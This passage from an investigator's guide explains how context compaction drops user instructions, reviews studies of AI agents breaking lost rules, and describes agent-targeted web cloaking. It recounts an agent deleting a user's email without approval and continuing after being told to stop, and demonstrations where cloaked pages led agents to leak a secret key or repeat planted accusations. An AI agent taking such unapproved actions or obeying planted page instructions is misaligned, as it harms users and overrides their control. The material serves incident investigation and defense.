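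The summarizing prompt affects what survives compaction. The default prompt for threshold compaction contains an instruction to record anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but doesn't mention restrictions set by the user. Anthropic also has a version of compaction that runs in the developer's own software, and its default prompt includes instructions to record the user's constraints, preferences and any promises made to them. Developers can replace either prompt. If a summary omits a user's restriction, investigators need the prompt to find out whether the model was instructed to include restrictions.

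The version of compaction that runs in the developer's software can also start too early, because it may count the same cached tokens several times after a web search on Anthropic's servers. In Anthropic's example, it calculates 334,400 tokens for a conversation that may contain only 63,000. Even a short history may therefore have been compacted.

Context editing, which runs on Anthropic's servers, clears old tool results but keeps the tool requests by default, so a model can still have a page's address after losing its text. Developers can set a minimum number of tokens to clear, and the server clears nothing if it can't reach that minimum. In that case, an investigator who applied the default rule of keeping three results could wrongly mark a page as absent. If the agent has Anthropic's memory tool, Claude gets a warning before clearing begins, so it may have saved important facts to a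 file.

### OpenAI's encrypted item

OpenAI returns an encrypted item that carries earlier state and reasoning forward, but people can't read it. With automatic compaction, the server creates this item partway through a response, prunes the context and lets the model continue. Developers may then delete everything before the item from their own copy of the conversation. Deleting this material keeps requests small, but it could destroy the only readable version of the history.

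The documentation is inconsistent about which messages OpenAI keeps verbatim. For the separate endpoint that compacts a conversation on request, OpenAI's *Compact conversation* describes the output as all user messages followed by one encrypted item. OpenAI's guide to compaction mentions only that the output can include items from the previous context. According to OpenClaw, which supports this endpoint, OpenAI chooses which messages remain, may keep some of the model's own messages, and doesn't have to keep every user message.

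The difference could decide a case, because an instruction to ask before paying would survive word for word if OpenAI kept every user message. Investigators should check the endpoint's output, where the retained messages are readable, rather than assume that it did. OpenAI tells developers to pass this output to the next call unchanged, so a saved copy should show which messages OpenAI kept.

OpenAI's guide doesn't guarantee that automatic compaction keeps any messages verbatim. It also doesn't make clear whether the model still receives older messages that the harness continues to send. Without confirmation from OpenAI, investigators should record that it is unknown whether the model received those messages.

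The encrypted item can also contain tool definitions. If a developer adds a tool during a conversation, automatic compaction saves its definition there, and the model can still call the tool. An investigator could therefore find no readable definition of a payment tool the model could use. Compaction that the developer triggers explicitly doesn't carry these definitions over. It also doesn't restore changes to the model's reasoning effort, so the model may reason less after compaction if the harness doesn't resend the setting.

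### Inspect and OpenClaw

Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models and agents. According to Inspect's *Compaction*, the framework normally starts compacting when the input reaches 90% of the context window. Developers can choose to use the provider's own compaction, have a model write a summary, clear old reasoning and tool outputs, or drop the oldest messages. The last method keeps 80% of the conversation by default, along with the system messages and the input messages that set the task. With every method, Inspect keeps the full message history and changes only what the model receives.

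OpenClaw also keeps the full history on disk. OpenClaw's *Compaction* describes how it summarizes older turns and leaves recent messages intact near the context limit or after a model rejects a request as too long. After a rejection, it retries with the compacted history. In a February 2026 copy of the OpenClaw documentation, the fields in each compaction entry include the summary, the identifier of the first message kept, and the token count before compaction. An investigator can use these to find exactly where the summary ends and the original messages begin.

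Whether pruning, OpenClaw's trimming of old tool outputs, leaves a record depends on the version. According to an apparently older description, OpenClaw prunes each request without saving the result. Newer versions save the trimmed view in a hidden transcript entry named `openclaw.cache-ttl`, so that OpenClaw can restore it after a restart. On an older installation, the absence of this entry is therefore only weak evidence that no pruning happened.

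OpenClaw's interface may not match what the model received. Its history viewers can show old images that the software no longer sends to the model, and extensions can add messages that the model receives but the interface hides.

| Implementation | What replaces the old text | What stays word for word |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, compaction | A readable summary | System prompt, recent turns if the harness keeps them |
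| Anthropic, context editing | Placeholders for tool results | User messages, recent tool results, usually the tool requests |
| OpenAI, automatic compaction | An encrypted item | No messages guaranteed |
| OpenAI, compacting endpoint | An encrypted item | The messages in the returned output |
| Inspect, summary | A readable summary | System messages and the messages that set the task |
| Inspect, dropping old messages | Nothing | The same messages and 80% of the conversation |
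| OpenClaw, compaction | A readable summary | Recent messages |

### Rebuilding the context call by call

1. Find every compaction marker in the session, including those in gateway logs and subagent sessions.
2. Fix the call of interest by its request identifier and time, then find the last compaction that took effect before the model wrote its reply.
3. Apply the rules in force on that call, using the harness version, the settings and the edits listed in the request.
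4. List everything that was present, from the standing instructions and tool definitions to the newest message.
5. Mark each item as verbatim, summarized, absent or unknown.

Products record compaction differently. AG2, an open-source framework for building agents, records when a compaction starts, completes or fails. According to AG2, a failed attempt leaves the history unchanged, so a start event alone doesn't show that the model lost anything. Google's Agent Development Kit stores each summary as a separate event, defined in its *Interface CompactedEvent*.

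| Product | What to search for |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A `compaction` block or stop reason, or `applied_edits` for context editing |
| OpenAI | A `compaction` item with `encrypted_content` |
| OpenClaw | A `compaction` entry, or `openclaw.cache-ttl` for pruning |
| AG2 | `CompactionCompleted` |
| ADK | An event with `compactedContent` and `endTime` |

If there are no markers, the provider's token counts can help. Without compaction or truncation, each call's input should normally be longer than the last, so a fall from 90,000 tokens to 15,000 strongly suggests compaction. The harness's counters are less reliable. OpenClaw's *Compaction behavior and settings* describes its figure for the current context as an estimate.

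Several programs may have shortened the same history, so investigators have to apply the rules in the order they ran. Suppose a harness drops the ten oldest turns, and Anthropic's server then clears all but the last three tool results. The server's rule applies only to what the harness sent, so an investigator who applied it to the full transcript would get the wrong totals. A gateway such as LiteLLM can also have a separately configured model write the summary and return it in a `compaction` block like Anthropic's, so the block alone doesn't identify the model that wrote the summary.

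An item should count as verbatim only if the evidence shows that its exact text reached the model on that call. If the item appears in the transcript but nobody knows which compaction or truncation rules applied, it should count as unknown. Counting it as absent requires positive evidence, such as a logged request without the item or a compaction whose summary leaves it out. Before marking an instruction absent, investigators should check the memory files that the harness loaded, later messages and the standing instructions, because the model may have received the same instruction from one of these instead.

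Investigators can rebuild several calls by starting with the first and updating the list for each later call. They add each new message and tool output, and at each marker they replace whatever the compaction removed. This takes longer than rebuilding a single call, but it shows on which call the model lost an item.

### The payment case at call 34

In the invented payment case, call 31 held 162,000 tokens. The system prompt, operator prompt and tool definitions accounted for 14,000 of them, including a tool that the harness had loaded after the first call. After call 31, the harness replaced most of the history with a 3,000-token summary and kept the newest 2,000 tokens of messages word for word. Calls 32 and 33 added another 4,000 tokens. Call 34 therefore held:

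14,000 + 3,000 + 2,000 + 4,000 = 23,000 tokens

A reader of the full record sees 169,000 tokens of distinct text, more than seven times as much as the model had in context when it made the payment.

| Item | Status on call 34 |
|---|---|
| System prompt, operator prompt and tool definitions | Verbatim |
| User's instruction to ask before paying an account not on the approved list | Absent |
| Supplier's page from call 12 | Summarized, with the new account number |
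| Other messages before the newest 2,000 tokens | Summarized or absent |
| Newest messages from call 31, and messages from calls 32 and 33 | Verbatim |
| Anything the provider added without reporting it | Unknown |

The summary names the new account but omits the user's instruction to ask first, and the instruction doesn't appear elsewhere in the logged part of the context. The model therefore made the payment without that instruction in its context, unless the provider restored it in unreported text. Investigators still need to check the operator prompt, since its payment limit may have required the agent to ask anyway.

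The instruction was lost in the summarizing call, so investigators should reconstruct that call too. The model that wrote the summary had both the page and the user's instruction in its input, but it kept the account number and omitted the instruction. The summarizing prompt may have covered only progress and next steps. Investigators should also compare the account number in the summary with the snapshot from call 12, because a copying error would look like an invented number on call 34.

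### What to keep at each compaction

A harness should treat each compaction as a model call and save:

- the complete input to the compaction, including any earlier summary
- the summarizing prompt, and the name and version of the model that wrote the summary
- the output exactly as it came back, even if it is encrypted or empty
- the first message kept word for word, and the first call that used the new context

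If the recorder stores each item once, the main extra item to store in the payment case is the 3,000-token summary. The harness should save its own copy of the summary because the provider may not keep one.

An investigator who has only part of this record can still draw some conclusions:

| What survives | What investigators can establish | What they can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| Only the readable summary | The summary text available to the model | The original wording, and whether an instruction missing from the summary ever existed |
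| Only the encrypted item | That compaction produced it | What the model knew about the earlier conversation |
| The encrypted item and the full earlier history | What the item could have drawn on | Which facts and instructions it carried forward |
| The full earlier history without the summary | What the model had before compaction | What it had afterwards |

If investigators had only the readable summary, they couldn't tell whether the user in the payment case had ever told the agent to ask first. The summary would look complete, and nothing would support the user's claim to have given that instruction. Investigators would learn even less from an encrypted item alone, since they couldn't check whether it mentioned the account.

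They could ask OpenAI to decrypt the item, or send it back to the API in a new conversation and ask the model what the user had said about payments. The model's answer would be only a lead, for the same reasons that a recited system prompt is. Compacting the saved history again wouldn't show what the original summary said, because the model might write a different one, perhaps one that includes the instruction.

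## How often compaction drops instructions and what agents then do

The payment case is invented, but a real agent may have lost a similar instruction in February 2026. Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, had told an OpenClaw agent to wait for her approval before acting on her inbox, but it began deleting her email. Researchers have since measured how often compaction loses such rules and how often agents then break them.

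### Summer Yue's inbox

The public evidence consists of Yue's posts and screenshots. Willison (2026) quotes the posts and describes a screenshot in which the agent reports the commands it is running. One command includes a comment about trashing everything older than February 15 that isn't on a keep list. Between 6:00 and 6:03 PM, Yue asks the agent what it is doing and tells it three times to stop, but it continues. She finally ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed its processes, according to Tom's Hardware (*AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*).

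The screenshot doesn't show why the agent acted, but Yue says her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction, "don't action until I tell you to". The same workflow had worked on a small test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue called trusting it with the full inbox a "rookie mistake".

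Yue's explanation is plausible, but others also fit the reported events. TechCrunch, which could not independently verify the events, says in *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* that the agent may have gone back to its instructions for the test inbox. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts when Yue added this inbox, so it may have extended that task to the new inbox.

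Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after Yue told it to stop, because she sent those messages after the deletions had begun. The messages may not have reached the model in time, since a harness can hold new messages until the current run ends. Readers told Yue that OpenClaw treats a plain "stop" as a built-in command, according to Tom's Hardware, but none of her messages in the screenshot was just that word.

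The session transcript on the Mac mini could settle much of this. OpenClaw describes it as append-only, meaning that the software adds entries without rewriting old ones. To confirm Yue's explanation, an investigator would need to find:

- a compaction entry after her instruction and before the first deletion
- a summary that omits the instruction
- a first retained message that comes after the instruction
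- no other copy of the instruction in the model's input, such as in a memory file

If the summary contained the instruction, or if the deletions started before any compaction, her explanation would be wrong. The mail account's records would show how many messages the agent moved to the trash. Public databases describe the deletions differently. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the agent as attempting to delete email, while the AI-generated text of the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* states as fact that it deleted hundreds of messages.

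When Yue asked the agent afterwards what had happened, it apologized and promised to save her request as a permanent rule. The agent's reply is weak evidence of what the model had in its context earlier, because her question seems to have mentioned the instruction.

### How often summaries lose a rule

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether rules survive compaction. They wrote 15 rules, such as an instruction to draft emails but never send them. In the main test, they put one rule at a time into the first user message of histories drawn from chats, tool-using agents and long research tasks. Most histories were about 100,000 tokens long. GPT-5.4 judged that, on average, only 17% of the rules were still present after compaction.

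That average covers eight setups with very different results. Two of them don't write summaries. One keeps the last five turns, and the other deletes less important words. These two preserved almost no rules, and without them the average rises to about 23%. GPT-5.4-mini, using the same summarizing prompt as OpenClaw, kept 98% of the rules in research histories but 6.7% in chats. The researchers had built each chat history from an average of 128 separate conversations, so a summarizer might have treated a rule from the first conversation as out of date, even though the rule began with "For the rest of this session".

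Several things affected a rule's chances:

- **Length of the history.** With only 10,000 tokens of tool use, retention reached about 90%. It fell as histories grew, because the summaries stayed at a few hundred tokens.
- **Position.** In tool-use histories, one open-weight model with OpenClaw's prompt kept 36% of rules from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last.
- **Wording.** Introducing a rule as an important constraint raised that model's retention from 24% to 38%.

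Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that repeated compaction drops more instructions. They used ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent has to rebuild a program without its source code. The task prompt forbids copying the original, using the internet or submitting work that isn't the agent's own. On average, 0.92 of these three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth.

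The number of rules omitted also depended heavily on the model. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The summarizing prompt for all three had an instruction to include constraints that should persist.

Salle and colleagues found much better retention in 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent. Of the 269 user constraints they found, 81% survived the next compaction, but the rate depended on the type of constraint. Summaries omitted 6% of the requirements for what to build, 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the limits on what the agent could change. Yue's instruction to pause for approval was about how to work, so it was one of the types omitted more often.

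The gap between 17% and 81% probably has several causes. Many constraints in the real sessions described the product itself, so a summary of the work would mention them anyway. The real sessions were also more coherent than the artificial histories, which were stitched together from unrelated conversations. But artificial histories can't fully explain the gap, because Wang and colleagues also tested 126 rules that people had written in GitHub issues, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them. They tested these rules mainly with fairly small open-weight models, which may write worse summaries than the models used in the real sessions.

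### What agents do without the rule

Wang and colleagues modelled another experiment on Yue's account. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not act until told to. The harness compacted the history once it passed 100,000 tokens, again with OpenClaw's summarizing prompt. A script then told the agent to carry on but never approved a deletion. The agent deleted no email before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted email afterwards in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

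The researchers took 20 runs to the point of compaction and continued each one five times with slightly different wording, so the experiment has only 20 distinct histories and 20 summaries. None of the 20 runs had a deletion before compaction, but the true rate could still be as high as 14%. In a better-controlled comparison, the researchers started from the same summaries and inboxes but repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, and the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

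Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested more models in shorter sessions. Each session sets a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, continues with harmless work, and ends with a request that the agent can't fulfil without breaking the rule. Software, not a model, checks whether the agent's final action broke the rule. None of the seven models broke the rule while it was in view, but after compaction they broke it 30% of the time. Each of these two rates comes from 189 episodes, because the study's 1,323 episodes are split across seven conditions. Violation rates after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

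Chen's strongest evidence that the missing rule causes the violations comes from a test on GLM-5.1. When the summary omitted the rule, the model broke it 60% of the time. The violations stopped when Chen put the rule back and left the rest of the summary unchanged.

Chen also had models act on summaries written by other models:

| Model that wrote the summary | Violations with DeepSeek acting | With GLM acting | With Claude acting |
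|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM had seemed safe because it wrote good summaries for itself, but it broke the rule about half the time when given a summary by DeepSeek. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summarizing model and not on the acting one. The table suggests that both matter, since Claude broke the rule much less often than DeepSeek when both used DeepSeek's summaries. The exact figures are uncertain because each cell has only 15 episodes. Still, investigators should find out which model wrote the summary, since it may not be the model running the agent.

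The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule appeared. Compaction didn't increase violations when the rule was in the system message, which harnesses usually don't compact. It increased them by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's instruction, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool output. The memory entry was part of the history that Chen compacted, so the result doesn't apply to a memory file that the harness reloads on every call.

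Violations increased most for rules specific to one company, by an average of 50 points, compared with 6 for general safety norms such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models often refuse to break the general norms even when nobody has stated them, but they have no similar default for a company rule like asking before paying a new account.

The studies disagree most about how often an agent breaks a rule once the summary has lost it:

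| Test | Violations with the rule missing from the summary | Violations with the rule still there |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox experiment | 28 of 75 sessions (37%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Chen's sessions, five models | 38% of 315 | 0% of 90 |
| ProgramBench | 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) | 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) |
| Real coding sessions | 7 of 24 constraints (29%) | 26 of 137 (19%) |

Someone who can place text in an agent's input can also deliberately make a summary omit a rule. Chen's figures in this table include such episodes.

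Chen's rates are high because every session ends with a request that tempts the agent to break the rule. In ordinary work, the agent may never have a reason to break it. In most ProgramBench cases, each of which follows one rule from one compaction to the next, the agent had no apparent reason to break the rule. In the real sessions, half of the lost rules never came up again. In both settings, Salle and colleagues found more violations after a rule was lost, but the differences could be due to chance, and they don't claim that the loss caused the violations.

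An agent can also comply with a rule that compaction has dropped. In Wang and colleagues' GitHub test, one compaction method kept fewer than 1% of the rules, but the model still chose the compliant answer 80% of the time when given two options.

Conversely, a model can break a rule that is still in its context. In Chen's study, nearly all such violations followed a planted message claiming that the rule no longer applied, but the study's long uncompacted history had only about 5,900 tokens. Wang and colleagues tested histories of about 100,000 tokens and found that gpt-oss-120b followed the rule 73% of the time with the full history and 32% after compaction. It followed the rule almost every time when they restated it after the summary. In a long session, a model can therefore become much less likely to follow an instruction even without compaction.

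### How far to trust the measurements

Chen kept the summaries very short. With a limit of 15 words, 23% of rules survived and agents broke the rules 28% of the time. With 300 words, 88% survived and violations fell to 7%. The headline figure of 30% is therefore partly a result of the short limit. But real harnesses compress far longer histories, and Wang and colleagues' histories were on average 182 times as long as what remained after compaction. A 300-word summary of a short test session may keep a larger share of the history than real compaction does.

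All three studies used language models to judge whether a rule had survived. In Wang and colleagues' study, the model's labels matched a person's on all 50 examples checked. Salle and colleagues had a person label 110 summaries and found strong agreement with the model's labels. The model's mistakes were mostly missing rules that it counted as present, so the true losses on ProgramBench may be slightly higher than reported. Chen's measurement has weaker support. The model's labels matched a simple keyword search in 83% of cases, and one of three models used as judges in a later check marked every rule as lost.

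### Why benchmarks hide the loss

A company could test its agent thoroughly and still not notice that compaction removes the agent's rules. Salle and colleagues varied the point at which compaction occurred from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. But GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on a benchmark in which agents reproduce research papers.

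The researchers attribute the stable scores to how benchmarks work. The goal stays the same throughout, and the agent saves its progress in files it can reread after compaction, but the rules exist only in the context. The score also measures whether the finished program works, so an agent that copied forbidden code could still score well.

The results changed when the researchers scored every run that broke a rule as zero. Runs without compaction then scored 0.03 below the average for their task, and runs with 32 or more compactions scored 0.28 below it. Long runs have more compactions but also more opportunities to cheat, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compaction. Still, a good benchmark score isn't reliable evidence that an agent's rules survived compaction.

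### Storing rules separately

In Wang and colleagues' chat histories, telling the summarizing model to preserve the user's rules raised retention from 1% to 25% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another, but most rules still disappeared.

Keeping the rules outside the summary worked much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any lasting instruction to a list, which the harness placed after the summary following compaction. The list held 90–95% of the rules, and compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%. In Chen's version, called pinning, the harness reinserts the exact text of each rule after every compaction. This used about 47 tokens and eliminated violations in the main tests, while agents still completed 99% of permitted actions.

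Wang and colleagues' extractor reads only what the user writes, so it would miss a rule in a company document. It also seems to have no step for removing a rule that the user later withdraws. Chen's method needs a rule that someone can quote, so it excludes unstated expectations. Saving a rule to a memory file, as Yue's agent did afterwards, is a simpler version of the same idea, but it works only if the harness reloads the file.

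An agent can ignore a rule even when the rule survives compaction. In the inbox experiment, the agent sometimes deleted email right after a reminder. It is safer for the harness to block deletions and payments until a person approves them. The experiment's deletion tool had no such check, and apparently Yue's setup didn't either.

A separate list would also let investigators see at once which rules the model had received, if the harness saved the list with each call.

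### From general rates to a single case

If the summary is still available, investigators should rely on it and ignore average survival rates. In the payment case, they know that the user's instruction was missing, and a study in which 81% of constraints survived doesn't make that less certain.

If the summary is missing, published retention rates are hard to apply. Retention ranged from zero to 98% within a single study, so a rate is useful only if it comes from the same summarizing model and prompt, with a similar history and type of rule. Investigators who still have the full history could compact it many times with the original settings. If the rule disappeared in 95 of 100 attempts, the original summary probably lost it too.

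Investigators also have to take into account that something went wrong in the session they are examining. In the inbox experiment, the rule was missing after compaction in 75% of all sessions but in 93% of those with a deletion. When harm has occurred, a lost rule can therefore be more likely than the general rate suggests. But this reasoning fails if the agent misbehaves for other reasons. On ProgramBench, 10 of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule did so before any compaction. Investigators should establish the order of events before they consider any percentage.

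Even if the rule is proven to have been lost, the agent might have broken it anyway. If losing the rule was the only relevant difference between the two groups in each test, about four in five of the violations that followed a lost rule in the inbox experiment would not have happened with the rule in place, compared with only about one in three in the real coding sessions. Neither figure is precise enough to decide an individual case. Removing and restoring the rule in the agent's own input would be better evidence for that.

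The studies can still help establish what an operator should have known. Chen's results appeared in June 2026 and Wang and colleagues' in August. A company that has since kept an approval rule only in the conversation, with no check in the harness, would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen compaction dropping the rule.

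## Finding out whether a website showed the agent a different page

In the invented payment case, the agent read a supplier's page at 14:05 and later paid an account that investigators can't find on that page. One possible explanation is cloaking, which means serving different versions of a page to different visitors. But websites have ordinary reasons for treating an agent differently from a person, so investigators who find a difference still have to work out its cause.

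### How a server recognizes an agent

*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) divides the signals a server can use into four classes. An investigator who opens the page later may differ from the agent in all four.

| Signal | What can identify an agent | How an investigator's visit may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | The User-Agent, a line in each request that names the software, such as `ChatGPT-User` | An ordinary browser gives its own name |
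| Network address | An address that an AI company publishes for its tools, or one in a data center | The investigator connects from an office or home |
| Software traits | How the program sets up an encrypted connection, and whether it runs scripts | Another program has other traits |
| Behavior | Typing, scrolling, mouse movement, the pace of visits | A person moves and pauses differently |

When a tool only downloads a page, the server has little behavior to observe, so it has to recognize the tool mostly by its name, address and software. An agent that operates a real browser is harder to recognize by name, but its behavior can still identify it. *FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026) compared seven such agents with a group of people as they booked flights, shopped and used a forum on a test website. Browser traits were of limited use where several agents shared them, but typing, scrolling and mouse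 movement distinguished the agents from people and from one another. The study's software used these differences to detect all seven agents, while Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for many websites, detected one.

*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) traces the difference to the software that controls the browser, which generates clicks and keystrokes through code, rather than to the model's reasoning. Investigators who repeat a visit should therefore use the agent's browser-control software, even if the original model is no longer available. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) uses traffic timing, network traits and browser interactions to distinguish one agent from another. A website could use the same signals to target one agent product, so a test with a different agent may miss the cloaking.

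### Two demonstrations from 2025

In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) built an internal website with a page of documentation for programmers. People who opened it got a harmless page. When the server detected an agent, it returned a page with instructions to authenticate using a secret key stored on the user's machine. The attack succeeded with all three models tested in Cursor, a coding tool (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro). It is designed to give the agent the real documentation once the agent hands over the key, so the user sees a finished task and has no reason to look further.

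*OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes two tests by SPLX, a security company. In one, SPLX invented a designer and set up a website that showed people an ordinary portfolio but showed AI tools a page accusing her of sabotaging products. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, repeated the accusations, and neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity flagged the inconsistency.

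In the other test, SPLX posted five invented résumés and served AI tools an inflated version of one. Atlas scored that candidate 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. When SPLX gave the same model the résumés that people would see, her score fell to 26, the lowest of the five. SPLX supplied this second set as local files, which could have affected the scores, but the other four candidates' scores didn't change. The altered résumé is therefore by far the most likely cause of the difference.

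Neither demonstration shows how often agents encounter such pages, because the researchers built the websites and sent the agents to them. Zychlinski doesn't report how many attempts each model had, and SPLX gives only one set of scores for each version. The models are also more than a year old.

### How common cloaking is on live websites

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues requested pages from the 10,000 most popular domains, identifying themselves as Chrome and as 15 other clients. They got usable results for 4,705 distinct sites. When they changed only the declared name, from a browser's to ChatGPT-User, 74% of sites returned the same page, 21% refused the request and 5% returned an altered page.

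Most of the alterations weren't specific to AI. An unknown research bot got altered pages on 2.9% of sites, compared with 3.2% to 4.6% for bots with AI names. The researchers read the suspicious passages by hand and found only four sites that addressed AI systems in text missing from the browser's copy. Two offered documentation for coding agents, one had an introduction for AI readers, and one, a major news publisher, inserted a bank's sponsored text.

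The publisher was evidently Time magazine. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* reports that Time and Mobian, an advertising technology company, convert the magazine's pages to plain text for agents and add ads with a sponsorship label. *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents* (Lane, 2026) found ads on about a quarter of the agent pages tested, where they made up 41% to 70% of the data. Google's search crawler got the same page as people, so an investigator who relied on Google's copy would have missed the ads. Fast Company Middle East describes another company, Oasy, that injects advertisers' messages for bots.

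These results suggest that hostile cloaking is rare on popular websites, but they are weak evidence about one suspicious page. A website set up for fraud is unlikely to be among the most popular. The researchers also couldn't send requests from AI companies' addresses, except by asking Anthropic's fetch tool to retrieve 326 pages, so they would have missed most sites that altered their pages only for those addresses.

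### Innocent differences

Cloudflare's *Markdown for Agents* describes a feature that can cause innocent differences. If a site's owner turns it on, it converts HTML pages to Markdown for any visitor that requests Markdown. The conversion removes headers, footers and navigation, so an agent wouldn't see a supplier's bank details if they were in the footer. It keeps the page's description and structured data, which site owners provide mainly for search engines and which can include text that people don't see. An agent could therefore read an old account number in that data while the visible page showed the current one.

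The saved response's headers help identify such a conversion, because `Content-Type` is `text/markdown` and `Vary` includes `Accept`. Markdown alone doesn't prove that the conversion was faithful, since Time's ads arrived in Markdown too. To tell the two arrangements apart, investigators can request Markdown while identifying themselves as a browser. Cloudflare's converter responds to the requested format, whereas Time's server, in Lane's tests, responded to the visitor's identity.

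Decoy pages are a defense against crawlers that ignore a site's rules. Cloudflare's *AI Labyrinth* describes how the company adds links that people can't see, which lead these crawlers into an endless series of pages. AI generates the content, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare unveils AI maze to trap unwanted web crawlers*. An agent that followed one of these links could bring back text that has nothing to do with the site. The site's owner can check for this, because Cloudflare logs both when it adds the links and when a crawler follows one. Existing links keep working for a while after the owner turns the feature off, so an agent could still reach a decoy. The investigators' own scripts could also follow these links.

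Differences between regional or logged-in versions of a page can look like fraud. A supplier with a separate bank account for each country might show one genuine account number to an agent in a German data center and another to investigators in London. An agent with a saved login may see details shown only to existing customers. Online shops also test prices by showing different ones to randomly chosen visitors, so two people in the same office may see different prices on the same page.

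Copies collected by other bots can mislead investigators too. Cloudflare's *Redirects for AI Training* describes redirecting verified training crawlers to the version of a page that the owner has marked as preferred, while people and AI assistants get the original. A copy from a training crawl may therefore never have been available to the agent at that address.

Blocks are by far the most common difference. In Chen and colleagues' survey, 82% of the refusals of AI identities used the standard "forbidden" code, and 3.9% used the code for "payment required". Site owners can add their own message to a payment request, according to Neowin's *Cloudflare's AI Crawl Control exits beta with support for customizable 402 responses*, so the agent may receive readable text about licensing instead of the article.

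An agent may still answer a question after a website blocks it. Chen and colleagues had six models answer questions from block pages and compared the results with answers based on the browser's copy. The rate of material differences was 83 to 100 percentage points higher than between answers based on two ordinary browser copies. If the snapshot from a run contains a block page, any account number in the agent's answer came from somewhere else.

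Blocking rules also change. In July, Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced that all customers could manage search, agent and training bots separately. Southern's *Cloudflare's AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot* (2026) reported new defaults for September 15, which could block even Google's crawler on sites that block training. In November, Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) introduced further controls for personal agents. A site that admitted an agent in August might therefore refuse it in a December test for reasons unrelated to the incident.

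### The comparison test

Two copies of a page can differ even when the same browser fetches them a minute apart, because headlines, ads and timestamps change. In Chen and colleagues' data, a simple text comparison found differences on 7.2% of sites when both requests came from Chrome, and on 7.7% to 8.9% when the second request used an AI name. An investigator who made only one comparison could mistake normal variation for cloaking.

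The study therefore fetched each page with Chrome at the beginning and end of a short series, with the other identities in random order in between. It then subtracted the page's normal variation:

excess difference = the smaller of *d*(agent, first Chrome) and *d*(agent, last Chrome) − *d*(first Chrome, last Chrome)

Here *d* is the share of all distinct five-word sequences in two copies that appear in only one of them. Suppose the agent's copy differs from the two Chrome copies by 0.40 and 0.38, and the Chrome copies differ from each other by 0.05. The excess is 0.38 − 0.05 = 0.33, and the study flagged any excess above 0.05. Together with a second measure that counts added text, this method found 97% of the changes the researchers planted on test pages and raised false alarms on 0.9% of live sites.

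A method that works well for a survey can miss the one detail that matters in a dispute. The supplier's page in the payment case has about 6,000 words, so replacing a single account number gives a difference of only about 0.002. The count of added text could also miss the change, because it ignores sentences that mostly match the browser's copy. Investigators should therefore compare the disputed facts directly, as well as the full text.

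A practical test has six steps:

1. Find out what the agent's tool sends. If the original request is missing, direct the same version of the tool to a server the investigators control, and record the name, address and requested formats.
2. Fetch the page with an ordinary browser, then under the agent's identity and several others, then with the ordinary browser again, all within a minute or two.
3. Change the declared name, the software and the network one at a time.
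4. Repeat every fetch at least three times, and repeat the whole series at other hours and on later days.
5. Extract the text from each copy and compare it, then compare the disputed facts.
6. Keep every response, including errors and redirects, with its headers, its time and the network used.

One round with three names, two programs, two networks and three repeats takes 36 fetches, or a little over a minute at the study's pace of one request every two seconds.

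It is worth testing with two unrelated programs, because a site may refuse one and accept another that sends the same bot name. Lane first tested Time's website with a single command-line tool, which was refused when it claimed to be GPTBot, ChatGPT-User or Claude-User. This suggested that Time blocked those bots and showed ads only to others, but a second program sending the same names got the pages, with ads. Lane concluded that the site's bot protection had probably rejected the first tool because it didn't set up encrypted connections the way those bots do.

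Repeating the test on later days helps remove chance results. When Chen and colleagues fetched the flagged pages again four to five days later, 90% of the alterations for AI names recurred. Of the 41 pages flagged by chance in comparisons between Chrome copies, five recurred.

| Pattern in the fetches | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary browser copies also differ from one another | Normal variation, such as ads or a price test | Whether the variation hides a deliberate difference |
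| The agent's name repeatedly gets different text, with software and network unchanged | The site, or a company that handles its traffic, now treats that name differently | The motive, and what the agent received during the run |
| The difference follows the network | A regional version or a rule about addresses | Which version the agent's address got |
| The difference follows the software | A page that needs scripts, or a defense against bots | Whether the agent's own software got the same result |
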